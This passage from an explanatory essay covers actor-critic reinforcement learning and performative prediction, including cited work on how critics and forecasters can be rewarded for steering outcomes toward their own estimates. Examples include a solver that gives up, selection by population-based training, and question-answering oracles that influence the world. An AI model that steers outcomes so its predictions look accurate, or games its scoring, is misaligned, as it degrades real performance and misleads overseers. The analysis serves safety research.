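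However, the actor learns from samples, not from the average. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an actor to choose between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and an option that always gives 0, with a fixed baseline of −1. Both rewards are above −1, so every update makes the option just chosen more likely, even if it is the worthless one. A few unlucky early choices can therefore make the actor increasingly likely to repeat them. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of training runs ended on the worthless option. Chung and colleagues also prove that the actor has a positive probability of choosing it forever. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after improbable actions, and the ordinary method does better on this problem.

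A baseline that is too high instead makes the actor less likely to repeat what it just did, which slows training but lowers the risk of getting stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy when the baseline is the true state value, because the best action's probability never shrinks toward zero. A critic whose estimates are far too low could therefore change which policy training ends with, even though it doesn't change the average update.

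### Where the proof stops applying

In practice the next state's estimate often enters the update too, and the action influences which state comes next. Schulman and colleagues' method, which many PPO systems use, estimates the advantage of an action as a weighted sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

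The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only one TD error remains, and the critic's estimate for the next state replaces the sum of all later rewards.

Suppose the quick method leads to a state with a true value of 0.3 and the careful method leads to one with a true value of 0.6, but the critic estimates the second state's value at 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$, the actor learns to prefer the quick method until the critic corrects its estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the actor learns from the actual returns, which are noisier, and prefers the careful method. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a task of balancing a pole on a cart with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. They also update the actor before the critic, because a critic updated first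 could fit the latest batch so closely that every TD error was zero, and the actor would learn nothing from it.

Clipping also breaks the proof, but for a different reason. PPO uses each batch for several updates. To prevent large changes, it ignores samples that would push an action's probability further than a set limit, often 20% from where it started. The baseline affects whether a sample pushes the probability up or down, so it also affects which samples PPO ignores. In the example with two methods, suppose earlier updates on the same batch have raised the careful method's probability from 0.6 to 0.75. With a baseline of 0.5, every sample would raise it further, so PPO ignores them all and the update is zero. With a baseline of −1, the quick method has an advantage of +1, so its samples push its probability back up. PPO does not ignore those samples, so the update favors the quick method,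 even though it earns nothing.

Many systems also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which is harmless if the standard deviation is effectively constant. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in GRPO, which uses a group's average reward in place of a critic, this division changes the length of the update but not its direction when groups are large. With a critic, the standard deviation also depends on the critic's errors. If advantages typically vary by 0.5 and the critic's estimates are 10 too high for half of the problems in a batch, the standard deviation rises to about 5, and the difference between a good answer and a bad one has a tenth of the effect it should.

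In small groups, the divisor depends on the same few samples that it rescales. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With such rewards, normalization shifted the balance that training settled on by up to 0.19, and trained language models came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

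*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies another distortion. Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails contribute nothing to GRPO's update, and the average reward in the remaining groups overestimates the true success rate on hard problems. With eight answers per group and a true success rate of 0.1, that average is 0.176. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. Without that division, the average update for a single problem still points in the right direction, because the missing groups would have had advantages of zero anyway. Leaving them out changes only how much weight each problem gets.

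### Estimates that choose the action

In some systems, the actor's update contains no returns. If actions are continuous, like the torque at a robot's joints, engineers can compute how the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ would change if the action changed slightly. They then train the actor to move its action in whatever direction raises the estimate. Suppose the true value of an action $a$ is $-(a-1)^2$, so the best action is 1, and the critic's estimate is too high by $0.5a$. The estimate then peaks at 1.25, and the actor settles there. If the estimate were too high by the same amount for every action, it would still peak at 1. Schulman and colleagues note that two methods of this kind worked when tuned well, though on problems with fewer dimensions than their own.

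Other systems score several possible actions and take the one with the highest estimate, as the household agent in ALFWorld did. A small error in these estimates has no effect unless it changes which action scores highest, in which case the system takes a different action.

Tree search can use a critic to prune lines of play or reasoning that look unpromising. Errors compound in a deep tree. If the critic keeps the right branch 90% of the time at each of ten levels, the right line survives to the end only 35% of the time. A pruned branch also never produces an outcome that could correct its low estimate.

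Finally, the actor and critic may share most of their layers, with separate outputs at the end. Schulman and colleagues suggested this so that both could use the same features. Training the critic then changes layers that the actor relies on, so it can alter behavior even if nothing uses the estimate. The effect grows with the critic's errors. If returns are in the hundreds, the critic's gradients may be much larger than the actor's unless engineers scale them down. But there is no obvious reason for this to move outcomes toward the estimate, because that would require the outcome to depend on the estimate itself.

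### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let $R(v)$ be the outcome after the forecast $v$ is published, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph runs from the left side of a square to the right side without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where $R(v) = v$ and the forecast is still true after publication.

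Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, adapted the idea to machine learning. Their standard example is a bank whose model rates a customer as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. To describe such cases, they let the distribution of the data depend on the model. For a critic with weights $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the distribution of episodes that occur when the system uses that critic. If $\ell(z;\phi)$ is the critic's loss on an episode $z$, there are two kinds of solution:

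$$\text{stable: } \phi_S \in \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_S)}\, \ell(z;\phi) \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } \phi_O \in \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\, \ell(z;\phi)$$

A *performatively stable* critic fits the episodes that result from its own use at least as well as any other critic would. A *performatively optimal* critic has the lowest loss when each possible critic is scored on the episodes that result from its own use. With an unrestricted critic and squared error, a stable critic's estimates are accurate, but an optimal critic's may not be.

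A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows that a stable forecast may not have the lowest expected error. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\,(v - 0.5)$ when the forecast is $v$. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it makes the probability of heads 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 raises the probability only to 0.767, so it is inaccurate. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable.

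Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this the difference between *learning* and *steering*. A model's loss can fall because the model fits the current data better (learning) or because its use shifts the data toward something easier to predict (steering).

### A solver that gives up

Suppose a solver has a 0.1 chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Before it starts, a critic estimates the probability that the system will solve the problem. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system allows one try. Otherwise it allows up to 20, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.878$.

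An estimate of 0.1 is accurate, because it leads to one try and a success rate of 0.1. An estimate of 0.878 is also accurate, because it leads to 20 tries and a success rate of 0.878. The table shows what happens from four starting estimates if engineers collect many episodes and then refit the critic to them.

| Starting estimate | Tries allowed | Actual success rate | Expected squared error | Estimate after retraining |
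|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.878 | 0.184 | 0.878 |
| 0.878 | 20 | 0.878 | 0.107 | 0.878 |

Every start below 0.5 ends at 0.1, every other start ends at 0.878, and further retraining changes neither result. If the critic learns from one episode at a time, luck also matters. Suppose it starts at 0.55 with a step size of 0.1. A single failure lowers the estimate to 0.495, so the system now allows only one try per problem. That try fails nine times out of ten, so the estimate usually keeps falling toward 0.1. From 0.1, the quickest way back over the threshold is six successes in a row, which has a probability of one in a million.

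The critic here could be a single stored number, and retraining it could be simple averaging. Such a critic doesn't represent the solver or the threshold, and it doesn't need a goal of making the solver fail. The outcome depends on the estimate only because an engineer wrote a rule that connects them.

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 0.1, which makes the solver give up after one try. The loss is lower there because failure after one try (90% likely) is slightly more predictable than success within 20 tries (87.8% likely), and the expected squared error depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether the solver succeeds. With 25 tries instead of 20, the higher success rate would be 0.928 and its expected squared error 0.067, so the lowest-loss estimate would be the one that keeps the solver working.

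The gain comes entirely from steering. On episodes with 20 tries, an estimate of 0.1 would have a squared error of 0.713, compared with 0.107 for the original estimate. The error falls to 0.090 only once the system acts on the new estimate and stops trying, so an engineer who compared the two estimates on existing data would never choose 0.1. Ordinary retraining in this example does not favor an estimate for its effect on the outcome, but whether training can do so is a separate question.

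A calibration check would not reveal the problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that stability is easy to verify from a model's own data, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what would happen under every other model. In the solver's case, the logs would show an estimate of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.1, but not what 20 tries would have achieved.

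### When retraining settles down

If the rule were reversed, so that problems with low estimates got 20 tries, no estimate would be accurate. An estimate of 0.1 would lead to a success rate of 0.878. Retraining would raise the estimate to 0.878, the system would then allow only one try, the success rate would fall back to 0.1, and the cycle would repeat. This does not contradict the argument from the 1950s, which assumes a continuous response, because the success rate here jumps at the threshold. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of some American school districts, which use a similar rule when they forecast which students may not graduate and give those students extra help.

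Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that rules out such cycles. For a single estimate with squared error, the average outcome must always move by less than the estimate does. If raising the estimate by 0.1 never changes the average outcome by more than 0.05, there is only one stable estimate, and each round of retraining at least halves the distance to it. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the stable and optimal solutions are also close together. Any hard threshold violates the condition, because a tiny change in the estimate can change the outcome a lot. A system that raised the number of tries smoothly with the estimate could also violate it if the rise were steep enough.

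The basic framework also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. This assumption poorly fits an actor in training, whose behavior depends on all its past updates as well as on the current critic. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the new distribution depends on the previous one. Stability then also requires that the data have stopped changing.

### Choosing among accurate estimates

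Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster that takes its own influence into account and gives whichever forecast has the best expected score. In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is $p$, the probability of a run is

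$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Three forecasts, called *fixed points*, remain accurate after publication: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining moves a forecast of 0.5 down toward 0.1, with the first round giving 0.476, and a forecast of 0.7 up toward 0.9, with the first round giving 0.718. The forecast ends at 0.6 only if it starts there.

The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not distinguish between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. It is 0.24 at 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, a fixed point that lies between others is never the best of them.

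But the newspaper gets the lowest expected squared error by forecasting a run with certainty, which is not a fixed point. The probability of a run is then 0.946, and the expected squared error is 0.054. This forecast exaggerates the danger and helps to cause it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The solver is an exception because its success rate is flat on either side of the threshold, so a small exaggeration has no effect on the outcome.

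For forecasts with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired, but it then penalizes errors of the same size very unevenly. If the outcome's probability can shift as much as the forecast does and the permitted inaccuracy is 0.01, the penalty for the same small error is about 130,000 times as large near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Such rules also favor either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy.

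As an alternative, Oesterheld and colleagues propose holding the outcome distribution fixed while improving the forecast, then updating the distribution and repeating, as ordinary retraining does. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast, or fixed point, and the starting point determines which one. They consider this safer because the choice between fixed points then serves no goal. The result can still be bad, since a newspaper that started with a 0.7 probability of a bank run would help to cause one. They suggest using such forecasters only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

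### Low estimates that nobody tests

A low estimate can also persist when it is wrong. In the earlier example where the critic puts the careful method at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the actor sticks to the quick method, so no outcome ever corrects the estimate. In the solver example, by contrast, the estimate of 0.1 was true of what the system did. The false estimate of 0.2 doesn't make the careful method any worse, but it prevents the system from finding out how good the method is.

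Ordinary bad luck can produce such an estimate. If the actor tries the careful method twice, both tries fail with probability 0.16. If both fail, a critic that averages past outcomes estimates the careful method at 0, and an actor that always picks the highest estimate will not try it again if the quick method has succeeded even once. Overestimates do not last this way. If the critic puts the careful method at 0.9, the actor uses it, and the estimate falls to 0.6 as the outcomes come in. So in systems that act on the highest estimate, the errors that last tend to be underestimates of actions the system has stopped taking.

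Exploration fixes this problem. Suppose the actor uses the careful method in a random 5% of episodes and the critic has a step size of 0.1. After three uses, which take about 60 episodes, the critic's estimate for the careful method has risen on average from 0.2 to 0.308, above the quick method's 0.3. Chung and colleagues prove a similar result for policy gradients. If the system samples every action with high enough probability at each step, the actor converges to the best policy, because poor updates can no longer prevent the system from collecting the data that would correct them.

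For the solver, more data of the same kind doesn't help, since another million episodes with one try would only confirm the estimate of 0.1. The system has to vary the number of tries independently of the estimate. Suppose it allows 20 tries in a random 10% of episodes. If the critic's input does not include the number of tries, its estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.178, still well below the threshold of 0.5. To exceed the threshold, the system would need to allow 20 tries in more than 51% of episodes, chosen at random.

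If the critic's input does include the number of tries, 10% is enough. The critic can then learn that the success rate is 0.1 with one try and 0.878 with 20, and the system can compare the two before it decides. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the bank, which could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate. Another option is to train only on episodes where the system ignores the estimate. The added data help only if engineers use them to choose the better outcome; using them to find the estimate with the lowest loss would lead to 0.1 again.

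### When the environment adapts to the policy

In the solver example, the chance of success per try was constant, and only the number of tries changed. The environment can also change in response to the actor. For example, pedestrians may behave differently around self-driving cars. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to such cases by letting both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn a higher return in the environment that its use produces. It is optimal if it earns the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

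Acting on accurate value estimates can lower the average reward, as a one-state example shows. Suppose the actor takes action A with probability $q$ and otherwise takes B. A gives a reward of $0.5 - 0.2q$ and B gives $0.5 + 0.2q$. At $q = 0.25$, A yields 0.45 and B yields 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A critic that reports these values correctly leads the actor to stop taking A. Then $q = 0$, and B yields only 0.5. The critic was accurate before the change and can be accurate again after it, but the average reward has fallen. The policy that always takes B is stable because both actions yield the same reward at $q = 0$, so the actor has no reason to try A again.

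Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an approximately stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and training adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount of 0.9 and both measures of the environment's sensitivity at only 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty weight above about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the return is at most 10, so a penalty that large would leave rewards with almost no influence on the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty.

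Later work has tried to weaken the assumptions or improve the target. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for optimal policies instead of stable ones. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, examines what is possible when the environment can respond to the policy in any way, including sudden jumps.

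For ordinary forecasts, Farina and Perdomo found that randomizing is enough. In the reversed solver, where no single estimate is accurate, the system could choose randomly between an estimate of 0.5 and one just below it. If it chose the lower one 51% of the time, the overall success rate would be 0.5, so the estimates would be right on average.

In reinforcement learning, randomizing between policies achieves only a weaker kind of stability, which Mandal calls *local*. The local measure adds up how much a different choice of action would gain in each state, weighted by how often the current policies visit that state. A *global* measure instead weights each state by how often the alternative policy would visit it. States that the current policies never reach add nothing to the local measure, even if the alternative policy would spend most of its time there. Mandal constructs a chain of states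 in which randomizing achieves perfect local stability, yet every mixture of policies is far from global stability.

Global stability is possible to within some margin of error if there is a limit on how much the policy can change the probabilities of moving between states. The margin shrinks as that limit gets tighter, but Mandal proves that no algorithm that learns only from the episodes its own policies produce can eliminate it.

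## Does training reward a critic for making its estimates come true?

A critic's error can fall because its estimates improve or because the system that uses them becomes easier to predict. Gradient descent adjusts a weight based only on the effects that the gradient calculation traces. In ordinary critic training, the calculation traces the weight's effect on the estimate, but not the estimate's effect on the actor's behavior and the outcome. Procedures that compare whole training runs don't have this limit, because they keep whichever run ends with a good score, regardless of how it was achieved.

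### What the gradient leaves out

Suppose the episodes $z$ that a system produces depend on the critic's weights $\phi$, as in performative prediction. If the dependence is smooth, the gradient of the critic's expected loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\,\ell(z;\phi)\big]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\,\nabla_\phi\log\mathcal{D}(z;\phi)\big]}_{\text{steering}}$$

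The learning term measures how changing the estimates affects the loss on a fixed set of episodes, and the steering term measures how it affects the loss by changing which episodes occur. Outcome regression computes only the learning term. It treats each recorded return $G_t$ as a constant, so the gradient of the squared error is $2\,(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t)\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_t)$, regardless of what caused the return.

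The coin from the previous section, which lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\,(v-0.5)$ when the forecast is $v$, shows the effect of this omission. At the stable forecast of 0.75, the learning term is zero, so ordinary training leaves the forecast there. The steering term is −0.1, so a slightly higher forecast would lower the expected error by making heads more likely. Training that included this term would raise the forecast to 0.833, where the learning term (+0.133) and the steering term (−0.133) cancel.

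The update leaves any accurate estimate unchanged because its error is small, whether or not the estimate brought about its own outcome. The solver's critic stays at 0.1 for this reason, and it would be equally stable at 0.878, even though the expected error there is higher.

Engineers could restore the steering term, but only by using accuracy as a reward, training the critic by trial and error, and scoring each estimate on the episode that followed from its use. They might do this with a critic that reasons in text.

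### When the target is another estimate

The semi-gradient update in TD learning also holds its target fixed, although the critic's own next estimate is part of it. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, analyzed the alternative of differentiating the later estimate as well. With $\delta_t$ for the TD error, the simplest version of this residual gradient, which Wang and colleagues set beside the ordinary update, is

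$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\big(\nabla \hat v(S_t;w) - \gamma\,\nabla \hat v(S_{t+1};w)\big)$$

In the earlier example, A leads to B, and leaving B gives a reward of 1. The semi-gradient update raised $V(A)$ from 0 to 0.1 and left $V(B)$ at its correct value of 1. With the same step size of 0.1, the residual gradient also raises $V(A)$ to 0.1, but it lowers $V(B)$ to 0.9, moving a correct estimate toward an incorrect one. The next update, on leaving B, raises $V(B)$ only to 0.91. After many passes both estimates reach 1, because nothing in this example is random.

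When transitions are random, the critic's estimates can stay wrong permanently. Suppose A leads to B or C with equal probability, and leaving B gives 1 while leaving C gives 0. The true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The simple residual gradient settles on 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because these values keep the changes between steps as small as possible. If B and C were each the first of nine states in a row before the final reward of 1 or 0, their estimates would settle at 0.55 and 0.45, and the estimates for later states would move gradually toward the final reward, even though the outcome was already certain at B or C. A correct residual gradient needs two independent samples of the next state for each update. According to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), the problem disappears in deterministic environments, where repeated samples are identical.

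The residual gradient thus gives credit for making a later estimate agree with an earlier one, but only an estimate inside the network changes. State B still gives a reward of 1, whatever value the critic assigns to it. If an actor relied on that value, the change could affect its behavior, but the gradient would not include that effect.

Baird studied the method for its stability. Semi-gradient TD is not gradient descent on any fixed loss, and with a neural network it can diverge. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves that the weights of very wide two-layer networks converge, the first such guarantee in that setting. Practitioners used semi-gradients long before this proof, and *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, including DQN, SAC and PPO, train their critics with them.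 A third family, gradient TD, takes the full gradient of a related loss and has stronger guarantees. This gradient still averages over a given distribution of states, so it gives no credit for changing which states the system visits.

A large critic built on a transformer can score every token of a text in one pass, and its computation at token 500 can use intermediate results from token 20. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that gradients flow back through the same connections, so training shapes the early computation partly to improve later predictions. The critic might therefore lose a little accuracy at token 20 to gain more at token 500. This tradeoff can't change the outcome the critic is predicting, because the text is already complete when the critic reads it.

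### Gradients through imagined episodes

Gradients can pass through a world model, unlike a real environment, because a world model is a network. When a critic trains on imagined episodes, networks produce all the rewards, states and actions, so the gradient calculation could run back through the entire episode. Engineers prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that leaves a number's value unchanged but makes the calculation treat it as a constant.

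In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent. Its actor learns from how each imagined action would change the value estimates that follow. Its critic learns to fit the same estimates, but a stop-gradient keeps its loss from sending gradients back through them. The world model stays fixed during this phase, and the actor's and critic's losses each change only their own network's weights.

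Later agents keep the arrangement. *DreamFormer* (2026), a system for robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions, also takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They freeze its large transformer and train only small output networks for the policy and the value. They found that training the whole transformer helps slightly, but requires keeping the losses for predicting the world and the reward so that it doesn't lose those abilities.

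A stop-gradient can block credit for a critic's influence on its training data without removing that influence. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes a robot controller with a stop-gradient that shields the actor, the world model and the target copy of the critic. Yet at every step a planner ranks possible action sequences partly by the critic's estimates, and the robot executes the first action of the resulting plan. The critic then trains on the resulting data, so an error in its estimates can change what it later learns from. The team reduced this effect by training several critics and lowering a plan's score when they disagreed. This treats the influence as a source of error rather than as something the critic is trying to use.

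The effect of removing the stop-gradient depends on which weights the critic's loss can change. In the first Dreamer, the loss changes only the critic's own weights. The target depends on those weights because it includes the critic's estimates for later states, so removing the stop-gradient would give a form of residual gradient.

If the loss could also change the world model, imagined outcomes would move toward the estimates. Suppose the critic estimates 0.6 and the imagined return is 0.2. A step that closes a tenth of the gap from each side would lower the estimate to 0.56 and raise the imagined return to 0.24. The estimate would be coming true only in imagination, but an actor trained in that world model would learn from rewards that don't exist.

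The credit would reach real behavior if the critic's loss could change the actor. Suppose the actor uses the careful method, which succeeds 60% of the time, while the critic estimates a value of 0.3. The loss would raise the estimate, but it would also push the actor toward the quick method, whose 30% success rate matches the estimate. The actor would then literally be rewarded for making the estimate come true. None of the Dreamer-style agents above train this way. Actor and critic are less separate when they share layers, although a stop-gradient still keeps the critic's loss from crediting those layers for changing the target.

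Researchers have removed the stop-gradient in a related kind of training, where a network learns to predict its own future internal representation. A constant representation is perfectly predictable but useless. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tang, Guo and colleagues ran 100 small, randomly generated problems with representations made of two vectors that started at right angles. The vectors stayed nearly at right angles when the stop-gradient was in place and the predictor was kept at its optimum. When gradients also flowed into the target, the vectors began to line up, so the representation was losing information. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which trains one network on this task together with reward and value prediction, uses a stop-gradient to keep gradients out of the target.

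Tang and colleagues note that value learning is less exposed to this problem, because rewards tie the estimates to something outside the network. But rewards can constrain the estimates only weakly. If the only reward comes at the end of a 1,000-step episode and there is no discounting, a critic that always outputs 0.5 has a TD error of zero on 999 of the steps.

### Selection among whole runs

Gradient descent is seldom the only process that shapes a network. Engineers also try different settings, train several copies, and keep the run or checkpoint with the best score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this selection can favor learners that change their own data.

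They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the score, and *hidden* if the training method would not lead even a learner with unlimited capacity and experience to that behavior. For example, overfitting to a test set would raise the test score, so the incentive is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

Their supervised test has two targets, both random numbers with an average of zero, so the best forecast for either is 0. But whenever the forecast for the second target is above 0.5, the first target has no randomness in the next round. A forecast just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first target's whole variance in the next. Plain gradient descent almost never learned to make such forecasts, as one would expect, since its gradient covers only the current round.

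The team then added *population-based training* without changing the loss function. In this method, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the worst fifth receive copies of the best fifth's weights and settings, and then all the settings change slightly at random. With large populations, learners often did forecast above 0.5, which worsened their score in one round but made the target easier in the next. Short intervals between copying steps made this more common.

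A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards were:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agents had a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counted, and ordinary policy-gradient training led them to defect. Population-based training made many of them cooperate, even when the team compared agents after every round. Foresight over several rounds cannot explain that case. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because of a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so receives a higher reward now. When they replaced the outer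 loop with one that maximized total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one round.

The result closest to critics came from an experiment with no outer loop. The team ran Q-learning with a discount of 0, where each action's value is the average reward that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. The runs began in the favorable state with one artificial memory of defecting and losing, and without this setup the agents always learned to defect. The estimates could not take the previous move into account, so they mixed an action's effect with the circumstances in which the agent usually took it. Training did not reward the estimates for their effects, yet a system that acted on them gave up immediate reward and got better circumstances in return. Behavior that looks farsighted is therefore weak evidence that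 training rewarded foresight.

Finally, the team simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, and it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused this extra change only in learners with accuracy above 60%, and below that level it caused less change. Because the simulation was designed so that such shifts would always occur, it shows that selection can speed them up, but not how large they would be on a real site.

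The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its surroundings more predictable then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage in the comparison. In the two small tests, this reduced the behavior to nearly its level without selection, though with ten learners and copying after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also ended the mostly cooperative Q-learning runs. It did not help in the recommender, because the copies diverged as their users changed and each learner moved between environments that called for different predictions.

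Most follow-up work has come from alignment research. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* extends the argument to engineers, because their tuning of a training setup is also an outer loop. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) cites Krueger and colleagues and studies language models that learn from users' reactions. There, the reward depends directly on how the model's words affect people, so no outer loop is needed to reveal the incentive.

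### Choosing critics by their error

The same reasoning suggests how selection could favor steering in a critic. Ordinary training leaves the solver's critic with an estimate of either 0.1, where the system gives up after one try, or 0.878, where it allows 20 tries. If ten runs start from evenly spread estimates, about half will end at each value.

Suppose engineers let each critic run its own solver and keep the critic with the lowest squared error. The expected error is 0.090 for the critic whose solver gives up and 0.107 for the other. If the engineers compare these two critics on 100 test episodes each, they keep the first roughly 70% of the time. With 1,000 episodes each, they keep it about 94% of the time. More testing makes the bad choice more likely because the critic whose solver gives up has the lower expected error. The engineers have therefore selected for a system that fails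 predictably, even though no update rewarded failure.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have observed it in a value network. The closest evidence is Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, which also selected learners by squared error, but it used tiny predictors in a setting built to expose the effect. Choosing once among ten finished runs is also weak selection, because it can only pick from what those runs have already learned. Population-based training selects more strongly because it copies weights and repeats the choice many times, so small advantages accumulate.

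The effect depends on scoring each critic on the episodes it helped to produce. If engineers score all the critics on one shared set of recorded episodes, the critic that best fits those episodes scores highest, and no critic gets credit for having changed them.

More often, engineers choose runs by how well the actor does, which would favor the critic that keeps the solver working. This also selects a critic for its effects. A critic that always estimated 0.99 would have an expected squared error of 0.119, the worst of the three, yet its solver would succeed 87.8% of the time. Choosing by return can therefore favor a critic whose optimism helps the actor over a more accurate one. Engineers who want a good actor may not mind, but they can't assume that the critic they kept is the best forecaster.

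### Question-answering systems and critics

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a similar kind of predictor. They consider a system that only answers questions and earns a reward when an answer proves correct. They find that it has an incentive to influence the world, because the state of the world helps determine whether the answer is correct, and that it can do so because people read its answers. For example, if people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may pull out and the company may fail.

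A critic whose estimates guide an actor fits the same diagram, with the actor in place of the readers. But the diagram describes what an ideal decision-maker would gain from, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes a system that chooses its answers to maximize expected reward, taking all their consequences into account. Regression does not choose estimates that way, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden.

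The analysis applies to a critic if the process that sets its estimates also scores them on the outcomes they cause. This happens when a critic is trained by trial and error while its estimates are in use, or when critics are repeatedly selected for low error on live episodes. The analysis would also apply if the critic had learned to choose estimates that make its future predictions more accurate, however it was trained. If nothing in the system uses the estimates, they can't affect outcomes and the concern doesn't arise.

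Everitt and colleagues also analyze the *counterfactual oracle*, a safeguard that Stuart Armstrong proposed. A biased coin decides whether people read each answer. If they read it, the system gets a reward of 0 regardless of accuracy, and if nobody reads it, the system gets +1 or −1 once the truth is known. So the system never has both the ability to affect the outcome and a reason to do so.

The equivalent for a critic is to hide its estimate from the solver in some episodes and train the critic only on those. If the estimate is hidden in a tenth of episodes, the critic doesn't train on the other nine-tenths. Engineers must also fix the number of tries the solver gets in the hidden episodes, and the result depends on their choice. With 20 tries, the critic learns an estimate of 0.878 and the solver keeps working. With one try, the critic learns 0.1 and the solver gives up whenever it sees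 the estimate, even though nothing has rewarded the critic for causing this.

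## Does predicting value well lead a network to plan or learn internally?

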